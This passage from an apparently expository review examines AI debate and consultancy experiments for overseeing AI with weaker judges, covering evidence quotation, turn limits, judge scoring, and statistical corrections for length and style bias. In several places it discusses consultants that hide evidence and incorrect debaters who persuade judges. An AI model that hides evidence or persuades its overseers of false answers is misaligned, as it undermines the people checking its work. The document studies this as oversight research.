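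An opponent can supply what a consultant leaves out, which probably explains much of debate's advantage over consultancy. But opponents do not always find the right passage. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, Michael and colleagues tagged the honest debater for failing to present important evidence when it was needed. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of error, at 67%, was the correct debater's poor choice of quotes. Often the debater did not use a passage in the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved an opponent's claim. Some debaters repeated quotes from earlier rounds instead of bringing new ones.

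These errors have different implications for experiment design. A consultant that hides evidence will probably do more damage as it becomes more skilled. A debater arguing for the correct answer should overlook evidence less often as models improve, although its opponent will also become more skilled. Michael and colleagues expect both trends and call for further tests of the second.

Some correct answers are hard to prove with quotes, even for a perfect debater. A story may show that a character is lonely through many small details without stating it. Khan and colleagues tagged 26% of debate errors as cases where the answer was difficult to demonstrate by quotation, and 14% as cases where it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than one or two sentences of context, so that a debater could not settle them with a single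 quote. On such questions, the honest debater has to select several pieces of evidence, fit them within the quote allowance, and explain how they combine, in free text that the software does not check.

### Evidence outside a single hidden text

String matching works well in QuALITY debates because there is one source, everyone agrees on its wording, and only the judge lacks access to it. Later work on the same dataset has kept the method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained models to debate against copies of themselves, shows verified quotes from the story in red in its transcripts.

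*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where no single document contains the answer. Checking quotes is not enough for such claims. A program could confirm that a sentence appears in a cited article, but the article might be wrong, or better articles might contradict it. The LLM judges in that study became more accurate with consultants who argued for the correct side and much less accurate with those who argued for the incorrect side. Debate gave steadier results. This is consistent with the story experiments, where the judge of a consultancy depends on the evidence one expert chooses to show, but the study did not isolate the choice of evidence as the cause.

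In the 2026 experiments from Carro and colleagues and from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, so the judge did not need verified quotes.

Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence that judges can verify, and suggest using simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. They also note that a strong model may know things from its training that can't easily be cited or checked with a tool. The judge has to rely on the opponent to challenge such claims.

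## How the number of turns is fixed or left to the judge

The length of a debate depends on the number of turns as well as the limit on each one. A debater allowed 750 characters per turn can write three times as much in six turns as in two, so experimenters also need a rule for when the debate ends. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, while Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop.

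Khan and colleagues chose three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time in each. They considered this the minimum for a real exchange, since a debater can criticise the opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third. In the interactive version, three rounds also give the judge two chances to comment. Of the 16 human judges they surveyed, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first.

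When the number of rounds is fixed, a debater who knows which round is last can save a false claim for it, because the opponent cannot reply. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have more reason to avoid lies when another round is always possible. Under their rule, the judge states a probability for each answer after every round, then either asks for another round or makes those probabilities final.

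In an early version of the experiment, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Those debates often ended too early because the honest debater, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing the argument was to someone who hadn't.

### What another round is worth

Michael and colleagues build their small penalty for extra rounds into the judge's score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at the first opportunity scores 0. One who stops at 50% scores −1, whichever answer is correct.

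Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer. If the judge stops, there is a 90% chance of scoring log₂(0.9), or −0.15, and a 10% chance of scoring log₂(0.1), or −3.32. The average is −0.47.

Suppose the judge is 90% confident and thinks another round has an 80% chance of raising this to 97% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 62%. (The two outcomes must average 90%, because a judge who expected to end up at 95% on average should already say 95%.) The round would raise the expected score by 0.12, to −0.35, before the penalty of 0.05 is subtracted, so the judge should continue. If the round would only move the judge to 92% or 88%, with equal chances, it would raise the expected score by about 0.003, which is less than the penalty, and the judge should stop.

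Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with a similar case in mind, reasoning that a judge at 90% would make up for it if confidence rose by only two points. The arithmetic is right for a judge who does reach 92%, but a judge can't be sure that confidence will rise. The penalty therefore discourages more rounds than their example suggests.

The judge's length penalty does not depend on the probability the judge reports, so it gives the judge no reason to exaggerate. A judge who is 90% sure but reports 99% scores −0.68 on average, compared with −0.47 for reporting 90%. Debaters have no length penalty, because with one, a debater who expected to lose could benefit from losing quickly.

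### When judges chose to stop

Michael and colleagues ranked judges by average score on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour, regardless of their scores. Judges ended human debates much sooner than the other kinds of session.

| Experts and protocol | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 3.8 | −1.20 |
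| GPT-4, consultancy | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The average judge beat −1, the score for saying 50% and stopping at once, only in human debates. Michael and colleagues attribute the poor scores elsewhere to the turn penalty, but the penalty only partly explains the score for human consultancy. The penalty for four rounds is at most 0.2, and adding that back gives −1.04, still below −1. Confident mistakes also lower a logarithmic score sharply. A judge who gives 95% to the wrong answer scores −4.3 before any turn penalty, so judges can be right 74% of the time and still do worse than someone who always says 50% and stops at once.

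Judges who were free to end a debate also sometimes ended it too soon. Michael and colleagues attribute 33% of judges' mistakes in human debates to premature endings. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they judged that the judge had stopped too early, after one round. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and ended the debate immediately, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. The corresponding figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%.

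Judges got only about 24 of the 154 human debates wrong, so 33% is about eight debates. The tags also describe only these errors. If judges ended a quarter of their successful debates after one round too, stopping then would not suggest that the verdict was wrong. The researchers blame early endings based on their reading of the transcripts, which is reasonable evidence but does not show how many of the eight verdicts another round would have corrected.

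Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the scoring rule did not count. Overconfidence may also have contributed. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time, and a judge who is too sure of an answer will underestimate how much another round could help.

Michael and colleagues propose a minimum of two rounds to prevent the one-round endings, and a compulsory extra round after a judge changes their mind to prevent the sudden switches. Judges could still end a debate that had stopped being useful. Khan and colleagues cite early stopping as one reason for fixing the number of rounds at three. A fixed number prevents early stopping completely, but it also makes judges read on when they have nothing left to learn.

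### Fewer rounds, but how much less text?

Michael and colleagues describe their debates as "68% of the length of consultancies". That figure matches the ratio of the average number of rounds, but the experts' text in a debate was about 89% as long as in a consultancy (see the section on word budgets).

They also report that debates needed 61% as much evidence from the story. Multiplying the amount of new quotation per round by the average number of rounds gives the same figure. The evidence figure appears to be based on characters and the length figure on rounds.

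These estimates leave out the judges' comments. Judges comment more when there are more rounds, so including their comments would make consultancies longer relative to debates. But even if judges used all 750 of their characters in every round, a debate would still be about 80% as long as a consultancy. Debates did save judges a third of the exchanges and a good deal of quotation, but they probably saved much less reading than one would expect from the 68% figure.

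### Adding and removing rounds

Early human studies used very short debates. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested one turn in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and two turns in a follow-up, and neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that debaters who faced at most one refutation had less reason to make claims they could defend. But the earlier judges also had 90 seconds with the full passage and could not question the debaters, so the number of turns is only one possible reason the results differed from those of Michael and colleagues.

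Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds more directly, running debate and consultancy on 400 questions for up to six rounds, using GPT-4-Turbo experts with best-of-16 selection. In debate, weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge but did not improve with extra rounds. The best debate results with LLM judges came after one or two rounds. In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. The researchers suggest that judges became less inclined to agree with the consultant as they asked more questions.

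Khan and colleagues infer that in debate, the incorrect debater grows more persuasive to LLM judges over time, partly because the correct debater fails to find the best quotes. But in another of their analyses, GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the preference model that selects arguments, rated the incorrect debater's arguments as less persuasive in later rounds and the correct debater's as more persuasive. These results may differ partly because the judges differ, since a weak judge can lose track of a long transcript even while a stronger model finds the correct side increasingly convincing. However, we would then expect GPT-4-Turbo's own accuracy to rise, and it did not.

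If the word limit per argument stays the same, a six-round debate can be twice as long as a three-round debate, so the decline among weak judges could come from the amount of reading rather than the number of exchanges. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the total at 900 words in debates of one, three and six rounds.

The results also show that the choice of three rounds affects the measured advantage of debate over consultancy. With LLM judges, a longer session would have helped consultancy and left debate the same or worse. In the human study by Michael and colleagues, consultancy judges could take as many rounds as they thought worthwhile and used four on average. They were still less accurate than debate judges, so a shortage of rounds is unlikely to explain the difference.

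Later studies with LLM judges have also found little benefit from extra turns. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut three turns to one. For each pairing of models, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared verdicts on the same questions with and without rebuttals. The questions were competitive programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the short version, the judge saw the task, the proposed answer and the critic's opening assessment. The full version added two rounds of speeches from both sides.

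| Debater / judge | Questions | Same verdict in both versions | Change in error rate with rebuttals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 120 logic | 99.2% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 119 logic | 94.1% | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 982 code | 93.6% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 976 code | 96.3% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 988 code | 86.6% | −0.2 |

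No error rate changed by much more than one point, although the logic set is too small to rule out a change of a few points. Because of the rebuttals, the full debates used between 1.7 and 2.1 times as many tokens per task as the short ones.

Rebuttals can change a judge's verdicts even when its overall error rate stays stable. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, they changed 132 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the proposed answer to accepting it. Wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all verdicts while wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, so the judge became more lenient but no more accurate.

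The researchers limit their conclusion to verdicts on finished answers, since rebuttals may still be useful for training debaters. The judge in these tasks could also inspect all the material, unlike a judge in a debate about a hidden story. The GPT-4-Turbo judge gained nothing from later rounds even with hidden stories, but a debater that presented better evidence in each round might give the judge more reason to read the later ones.

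### Length as a result of the judge's belief

Letting the judge choose when a debate ends makes it harder to estimate later how length affects verdicts. Judges stop when they are convinced or no longer expect to learn more. The total length of a session is therefore partly a result of what the judge believed, and a regression that treats length only as a cause of the verdict will give a misleading estimate.

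Suppose half the questions in an experiment are easy and half are hard. Judges stop after two rounds on the easy questions and are right 95% of the time. On the hard ones they continue for four rounds and are right 70% of the time. The longer debates therefore have less accurate verdicts. But if the judges had stopped after two rounds on the hard questions, they might have been right only 60% of the time. In that case the extra rounds helped, even though the raw comparison makes them look harmful.

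Controlling for question difficulty would help if researchers could measure it well, but it would not remove the problem entirely. Two judges can read the same arguments on the same question and reach different levels of confidence, and the more doubtful one will ask for another round.

Comparing the two debaters' lengths within each debate partly controls for the number of turns, since both get about the same number. However, the difference in total length still depends on when the judge ends the debate. If one debater writes 100 more characters than the other in every round, the difference is 200 characters after two rounds and 400 after four. Dividing the difference by the number of rounds removes this effect.

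Even the average length per round can depend on the judge's belief. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, debaters see the judge's current probabilities before they write again. A debater who is losing may use the full allowance to recover, while one who is well ahead may write less. Longer turns would then be correlated with losing even if the judge did not penalize length.

The opening statements are safer to analyse because their lengths can hardly reflect who is winning. Both debaters write them before the judge has responded to any argument, and judges nearly always began close to even. An analyst could test whether these lengths are related to the probabilities the judge gives immediately afterwards, which every debate has, however early it ends. This would not measure the effect of length in later rounds.

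When the number of rounds is fixed, the judge's confidence cannot determine when the debate ends. In the static debates of Khan and colleagues, the debaters also finish the whole transcript before the judge reads it, so the judge's reactions cannot affect the length of any turn. Experimenters who use an LLM judge can also ask for a separate verdict on the transcript up to the end of each round, to see how the verdict changes as the debate gets longer without letting the judge choose which debates continue.

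## How verdicts are adjusted for length after judging

Even under a word limit, the two sides of a debate rarely write exactly the same amount. Researchers can use regression to adjust the verdicts for the remaining difference. The two best-known methods come from public rankings of chatbots, where a judge also chooses between two texts.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The judge favoured long responses, so a model could rank higher by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would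 be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's.

Their answer uses logistic regression, which adds up effects on the scale of log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), so 50% corresponds to 0, 73% to about 1 and 27% to about −1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds z back into a probability. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression predicts

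P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + φ(m,b) · tanh(d/s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ]

where d is the length of m's response minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of d.

The difference θ(m) − θ(b) measures how much better model m is than baseline b in general. The term γ(x) measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients set how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison. For example, a baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks, and allowing for this makes the other estimates more precise.

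The φ term is the effect of length, which Dubois and colleagues estimate separately for each model. The tanh function makes large differences in length count for less than they would in a linear formula. A gap of one standard deviation enters the formula as 0.76, a gap of two as 0.96 and a gap of three as 0.995, so a response that is already far longer than its rival gains almost nothing from more words.

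When the two responses are equally long, d is 0, tanh(0) is 0, and the length term disappears. The adjusted win rate is the average of what remains:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ]

In an invented example with no instruction term, suppose the difference in quality is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's responses are one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The log-odds are −0.4 − 0.8 × 0.76, or −1.01, which gives a win rate of 27%. Removing the length term raises the log-odds to −0.4 and the win rate to 40%. Some real adjustments were about this large, such as that for Claude 3 Opus, whose responses were about two thirds as long as the baseline's and whose win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The win rate of a Mistral-based model that used best-of-16 selection and wrote 28% more than the baseline fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

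The formula preserves two useful properties of a win rate. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and if m beats b 60% of the time, then b beats m 40% of the time. Dividing a win rate by response length would generally lose both properties.

To fit the regression, Dubois and colleagues first estimate each instruction's difficulty from all the models' results together. They then hold those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model from its own 805 verdicts, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the older scores. They penalize large coefficients to guard against overfitting and, for φ, against deliberate manipulation.

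The main evidence for the method is its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, adjusting for length raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (which is 1 when the order is identical) from 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers' resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could still be partly luck. Two simpler corrections did nearly as well. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference gave a correlation of 0.96, and averaging the separate win rates for responses longer and shorter than the baseline's gave 0.95.

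### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, turned its votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each chatbot a strength and predicts that the log-odds of A beating B equal A's strength minus B's. Elo ratings follow the same formula on a different scale. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added style covariates, which are measured features of presentation entered in a regression:

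log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values compare the two responses' length and their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each starts as a proportional difference, (A's count − B's count)/(A's count + B's count), which LMSYS then normalises so that the coefficients are comparable. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2% on this measure, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%, although both gaps are 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would give both gaps the same value.

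The regression estimates the chatbots' strengths and the γ coefficients together. LMSYS ranks the chatbots by strength alone, which amounts to setting every difference in style to zero. Unlike AlpacaEval, the method uses one length coefficient for all chatbots and has no term for prompt difficulty. LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the regression.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
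|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots, while one with one unit more lists would win just under 51%. Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists by nearly three quarters, presumably because long responses tend to contain more lists. A researcher who measured only lists would therefore attribute to them an effect that is mostly due to length.

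The small formatting coefficients still affected the ranking. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, and to 10th when it adjusted for formatting as well. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th with both adjustments.

These results also complicate the evidence for the AlpacaEval method. Dubois and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with votes from Chatbot Arena, which they call only a "silver standard". The votes were from before style control, and LMSYS's coefficients show that those voters favoured length too. The correlation of 0.98 therefore can't mean that the adjusted ranking matches a standard free of length effects. More likely, the GPT-4 Turbo judge favoured length more than the voters did, and the adjustment removed much of the excess.

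### Tone, loading time and other covariates

This kind of regression can include any measurable feature. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chatbot ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. In the raw votes, a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer the response that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more thought, but says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

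In April 2025, LMArena, the company that grew out of the Chatbot Arena project and is now called Arena, published a further extension called sentiment control. Arena counted the emojis in each response and had a language model sort its tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses won 78% of the time against negative ones and 64% against neutral ones. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, Grok-3 dropped in rank and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

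Debate researchers could measure how confident each argument sounds in the same way, but tone is harder to separate from content than length is, because a debater with a decisive quotation has good reason to sound sure. Arena instructed its classifier to ignore how positive the subject matter was, and a classifier for debates would have to ignore how strong the evidence is. Its mistakes would also carry over into the adjusted verdicts.

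According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company still adjusts for style by adding features to the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the company's open-source ranking code, includes this extension. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry on sentiment control, so it is unclear whether the current rankings use it. In May 2026 the company added two covariates for votes from a new kind of session, in which a user's chat with one model turns into a comparison of two. Voters in these sessions favoured the response on the left and models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat.

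Arena, however, returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes on search responses differently from votes on ordinary chat. Debate differs from ordinary chat more than search does, especially when the judge relies on the debaters for facts from a hidden text. Debate researchers should therefore estimate their own coefficients instead of using Arena's.

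### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object to correcting for length after it has influenced the judge. Their method, AdapAlpaca, instead gives the judge responses of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference responses to the AlpacaEval instructions, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a 300-word response from the tested model with a reference of 200 to 400 words. The match is loose, since one text in that range can be twice as long as the other.

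Hu and colleagues also tested why length helps. They divide the quality of a response into its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and its "information mass", the amount of information it contains. When they joined three copies of each GPT-4 response, tripling its length without adding information, the win rate fell below 50%. Responses to a prompt that asked for detail beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The GPT-4 judge seems to have rewarded information more than length itself. In a debate over a hidden story, removing the whole effect of length could therefore remove credit that debaters deserve for providing information.

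Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches by having people and GPT-4 judge three kinds of GPT-4 response. The third kind came from a "quality enhancement" prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table gives win rates against the ordinary AlpacaEval references and against the length-matched ones.

| Response | People, ordinary | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-4, ordinary, adjusted | People, matched | GPT-4, matched |
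|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Adjusted win rates estimate how responses would compare at equal length, so it is fairer to check them against people's verdicts on the length-matched responses. They differ from those verdicts by 5.7 points on average. Hu and colleagues instead compared them with people's verdicts on responses of unequal length, found differences of 7 to 24 points (16.4 on average), and concluded that adjusting afterwards is unreliable.

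Matching still performs better, with GPT-4's win rates within about one point of people's on all three kinds of response. (The published average difference is 0.99 points, but the printed win rates give 0.95.) The quality-enhancement responses are the most worrying case for adjustment. People preferred them to references of similar length 59% of the time, but their adjusted win rate is just below 50%, so the regression seems to have removed credit for real quality as well as for length.

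Matching can also show how much of an improvement from training comes from longer answers. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raised the smallest Tülu 2 model's win rate by 4.7 points against the ordinary references and 3.2 against the matched ones. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Khan and colleagues faced the same question about critique-and-refinement.

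Matching is harder in a debate than in a chatbot ranking because debaters answer each other. A researcher can't replace a second-round argument with one of a different length without disturbing the replies that follow. The program would have to match lengths during the debate, for instance by generating several drafts for each side in every round and choosing a pair of similar length. This would limit the debaters more than it would correct the verdict. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that adjusting a text's length can change its meaning or quality.

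### What debate studies do about length

A search of a preprint archive for debate studies that adjust verdicts for length returned seven papers on debate. None appeared to publish length-adjusted verdicts, though one search could have missed a study that does. The debate experiments it found handle length in other ways, mostly through limits in the debaters' prompts. For instance, Carro and colleagues set a word limit and forbid closing summaries, as Khan and colleagues had done.

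*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) varied the word limit from 30 to 300 and measured how prone LLM judges were to confidently choose a false answer. Most of the judges were least prone to this at 90 to 120 words. At greater lengths, the tendency rose again for some models, including Mistral 7B, but stayed low for Phi-4 14B. The researchers suggest that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs, while very long ones have room for distracting rhetoric. A regression on the difference in length between two answers would miss this effect if both grow longer together, because the difference stays near zero.

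An easier approach is to make a rule that style doesn't count. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the rules state that the judge will ignore speaking style, rhetoric and presentation. The experiment does not show whether this rule worked. Its jury of LLM judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions, and the researchers did not rely on the verdicts for their main findings.

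### A regression for debates

The chatbot methods translate to debate quite directly. The following model is an illustration with invented coefficients and comes from none of these studies:

log-odds that the judge picks A = τT + β(length of A − length of B)/100

Length is the number of words a debater writes over the whole debate. T is +1 if A's answer is correct and −1 if it is not. The coefficient τ measures how strongly the judge favours the correct answer when lengths are equal, and β is the effect of 100 extra words.

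Let τ be 0.8 and β be 0.5 per 100 words, and suppose the correct debater writes 40 words more than the opponent. If A is correct, the log-odds that the judge picks A are 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, so the judge picks A 73.1% of the time. If B is correct, both terms change sign and the judge picks B 73.1% of the time, so observed accuracy is 73.1%. At equal length, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 0.8 and accuracy is 69.0%, so the extra words added about four points. If the incorrect debater had written 40 words more, observed accuracy would have been 64.6%, and the adjustment would have raised it to 69.0%.

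A real experiment has to estimate τ and β from its verdicts, which is possible only if the gap in length varies between debates. If the correct debater wrote exactly 40 words more in every debate, a τ of 0.6 and a β of 1.0 would fit the verdicts just as well, but accuracy at equal length would be 64.6%. The regression needs debates where the gap is larger, smaller or reversed to distinguish the two possibilities.

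Statistical adjustment also needs many debates. Suppose the gap averages 40 words with a standard deviation of 30. With 400 debates, the standard error of β is nearly 0.4, so a true value of 0.5 would be hard to tell from zero. The four-point adjustment would have a standard error of about three points. With 4,000 debates, the standard error of β falls to about 0.12. An LLM judge can produce that many verdicts cheaply, but human studies are much smaller. Michael and colleagues had only 154 debates between people.

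The model needs a few additions before it fits real data. A constant term can account for a preference for whichever debater appears first, much as Arena does for the response on the left. A term for question difficulty has to multiply T, because judges favour the correct answer less strongly on hard questions, whichever debater defends it. The researcher then calculates the equal-length probability for each debate and averages the results. If some questions receive many more verdicts than others, weighting can keep those questions from dominating the average. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes similar weights, which keep the ratings from depending on how often the site samples each chatbot.

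When comparing debaters without an answer key, the difference between their strengths replaces τT, which gives Arena's model again. A β of 0.5 would equal 87 Elo points per 100 words. β would have been difficult to estimate from Khan and colleagues' tournament. A player told to write 300 words mostly wrote about 300, so skill and length were hard to separate except through the variation around each target.

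Consultancy has no second expert whose length could serve as the comparison, so the researcher has to choose a reference length. A strong verbosity bias can also distort individual consultancy sessions while barely changing average accuracy. Suppose that, with the same τ and β, the judge is right 69.0% of the time when the consultant writes at the reference length. If the consultant writes 100 words more, the judge accepts a correct consultant's answer 78.6% of the time but rejects an incorrect consultant's answer only 57.4% of the time. Because the consultant is correct half the time, average accuracy is 68.0%, only one point lower than at the reference length.

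### Correcting a single verdict

All these calculations adjust an average and do not change individual labels. An adjusted accuracy of 69.0% estimates how often the judge would be right at equal length, but does not identify which debates the judge would have decided differently.

Some uses of debate need a verdict on each question, such as when the verdict is a reward in training. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their kind of correction could be applied to reinforcement learning from human feedback. To correct one verdict, the researcher converts the judge's probability into log-odds, subtracts the length term, and converts the result back into a probability.

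Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 55%, A wrote 60 words more than B, and β is again 0.5. The log-odds of 55% are 0.20, and the length term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Subtracting the length term leaves −0.10, which corresponds to 47.5%, so the verdict flips from A to B. With a gap of 60 words, a verdict can flip only if the judge gave the longer side between 50% and about 57%.

The method requires a probability, not just a vote for A. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study reported probabilities. With an LLM judge, a researcher can collect several verdicts on the same transcript and use the share that favour A as the probability. Khan and colleagues also collected several verdicts, but for another purpose: they took the majority of three votes, which cut the judge's errors in debate by 19%.

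The researcher should also estimate β from the same kind of probability as the one being adjusted. A coefficient fitted to votes describes how often judges pick A across many debates, which differs from one judge's stated confidence. An overconfident judge reports log-odds that are too far from zero, so subtracting 0.30 will flip too few verdicts.

Correcting single verdicts can make them less accurate even when the estimate of β is perfect. In the example where the correct debater always writes 40 words more, the correction always moves the probability towards the incorrect answer, so every flip turns a right verdict into a wrong one. The adjusted average is still a sensible estimate of how well the judge would do if length had no influence, but a researcher who wants the right answer to each question would do better using the uncorrected verdicts.

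The chatbot studies can't show whether such corrections make verdicts more accurate, because they measure success by agreement with human preference. A correlation of 0.98 means that the adjusted ranking puts 38 chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters do. But voters can prefer a fluent answer that is false, and the order of the chatbots is little evidence of whether any one verdict is right. Debate experiments on questions with known answers allow a more direct test. A researcher can estimate β on half of the questions, correct the verdicts on the other half, and check whether more of those verdicts are right than before.

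## What each method leaves confounded

In the debate regression above, the correct debater writes 40 more words than the opponent, and the judge is right 73.1% of the time. Adjusting to equal length lowers that figure to 69.0%. The adjustment may make the result more or less accurate, depending on what the 40 extra words contain.

### Padding or evidence

If the 40 words are padding, the correct debater is repeating its main claim in new wording, and the judge mistakes the repetition for thoroughness. Without those words, the judge would know just as much and be right 69.0% of the time. The right figure to report is 69.0%, because the other four points came from a bias that happened to favour the correct debater.

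Now suppose the words are evidence: a verified quote from the hidden story and a sentence explaining why it matters. A judge who becomes more confident after reading them has reasoned well. Without them, accuracy would again be 69.0%, but only because the judge would have lost useful information. The correct debater had more to quote because the story supports its answer, so the adjustment removes a real advantage of telling the truth.

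The lengths and verdicts are the same in both cases, so the regression gives the same coefficients. More debates would make the estimate of β more precise but would not show which account is right. To find that out, someone has to read the arguments, or change them and ask the judge again.

Real arguments usually mix evidence and padding. Suppose half of any extra words are evidence, worth 0.9 in log-odds per 100 words, and half are padding, worth 0.1. The regression would still give a β of 0.5. Removing only the padding would lower accuracy from 73.1% to 72.7%, but the full adjustment would lower it to 69.0%.

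Entering quoted and unquoted words as separate covariates and adjusting only for the unquoted ones would help a little, because the correct debater would keep the credit for its verified quotes. But debaters also need unquoted words to explain what a quote proves, and irrelevant quotes can be padding.

For chatbots, Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as an undesirable mediator between the model and the judge's preference. They aim to estimate a controlled direct effect, which here means the effect of which model wrote the response on the judge's preference when the mediator is held fixed at a length difference of zero. That is a reasonable target for a leaderboard that wordy models had been rising on. In a debate about a hidden text, however, it is unclear whether length is an undesirable mediator.

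### When a better argument is also longer

Length can also be linked to winning when the extra words neither bias the judge nor carry evidence. Suppose the judge ignores length altogether. In some debates, one side finds a stronger line of argument than the other, and a debater with a strong line tends to explain it at greater length than necessary. Let s be the difference in strength, which is positive when the correct side has the stronger line and zero on average. Suppose that

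log-odds of a correct verdict = 1.0 + 0.3s

correct debater's lead in words = 40 + 60s

Solving the second equation for s and substituting it into the first gives log-odds of 0.8 + 0.5 × lead/100, with the same coefficients as before. A researcher who cannot measure s would again report an accuracy of 69.0% at equal length. But length doesn't affect this judge's decisions, and the judge is right 73.1% of the time when the two sides argue equally well.

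The mistake comes from the debates in which the two sides write the same amount. The lead is zero when s is −2/3, so the incorrect debater had the stronger line of argument in these debates. The regression uses these debates to estimate what happens when lengths are equal, but their results reflect the incorrect side's better arguments.

Unmeasured quality can also hide a judge's verbosity bias. A correct debater whose answer is hard to prove may write more to compensate and still lose. This would make longer arguments lose more often, so the estimate of β could be near zero even if the bias is strong.

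A preference model's rating of each argument could serve as a measure of quality, but the rating may itself rise with length. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo both to select arguments and to judge them, because matching the two gave the most accurate debates. If the rating model shares the judge's bias, controlling for its ratings would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

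The table compares adjusting the verdict with cutting the extra words before the judge reads them.

| What the extra words are | Adjusting to equal length removes | Cutting the words removes |
|---|---|---|
| Padding that sways the judge | A bias | A bias |
| Evidence | Part of the advantage of being correct | Part of the advantage of being correct |
| Needless explanation of a stronger argument | Credit for the stronger argument | Nothing that affects the verdict |

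A word limit works better than statistical adjustment when length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, because a debater can keep the strong argument and cut the rest. This assumes that the debater knows which words to cut. The assumption fails when a program cuts off the end of an overlong draft regardless of what it says.

### Too few debates of equal length

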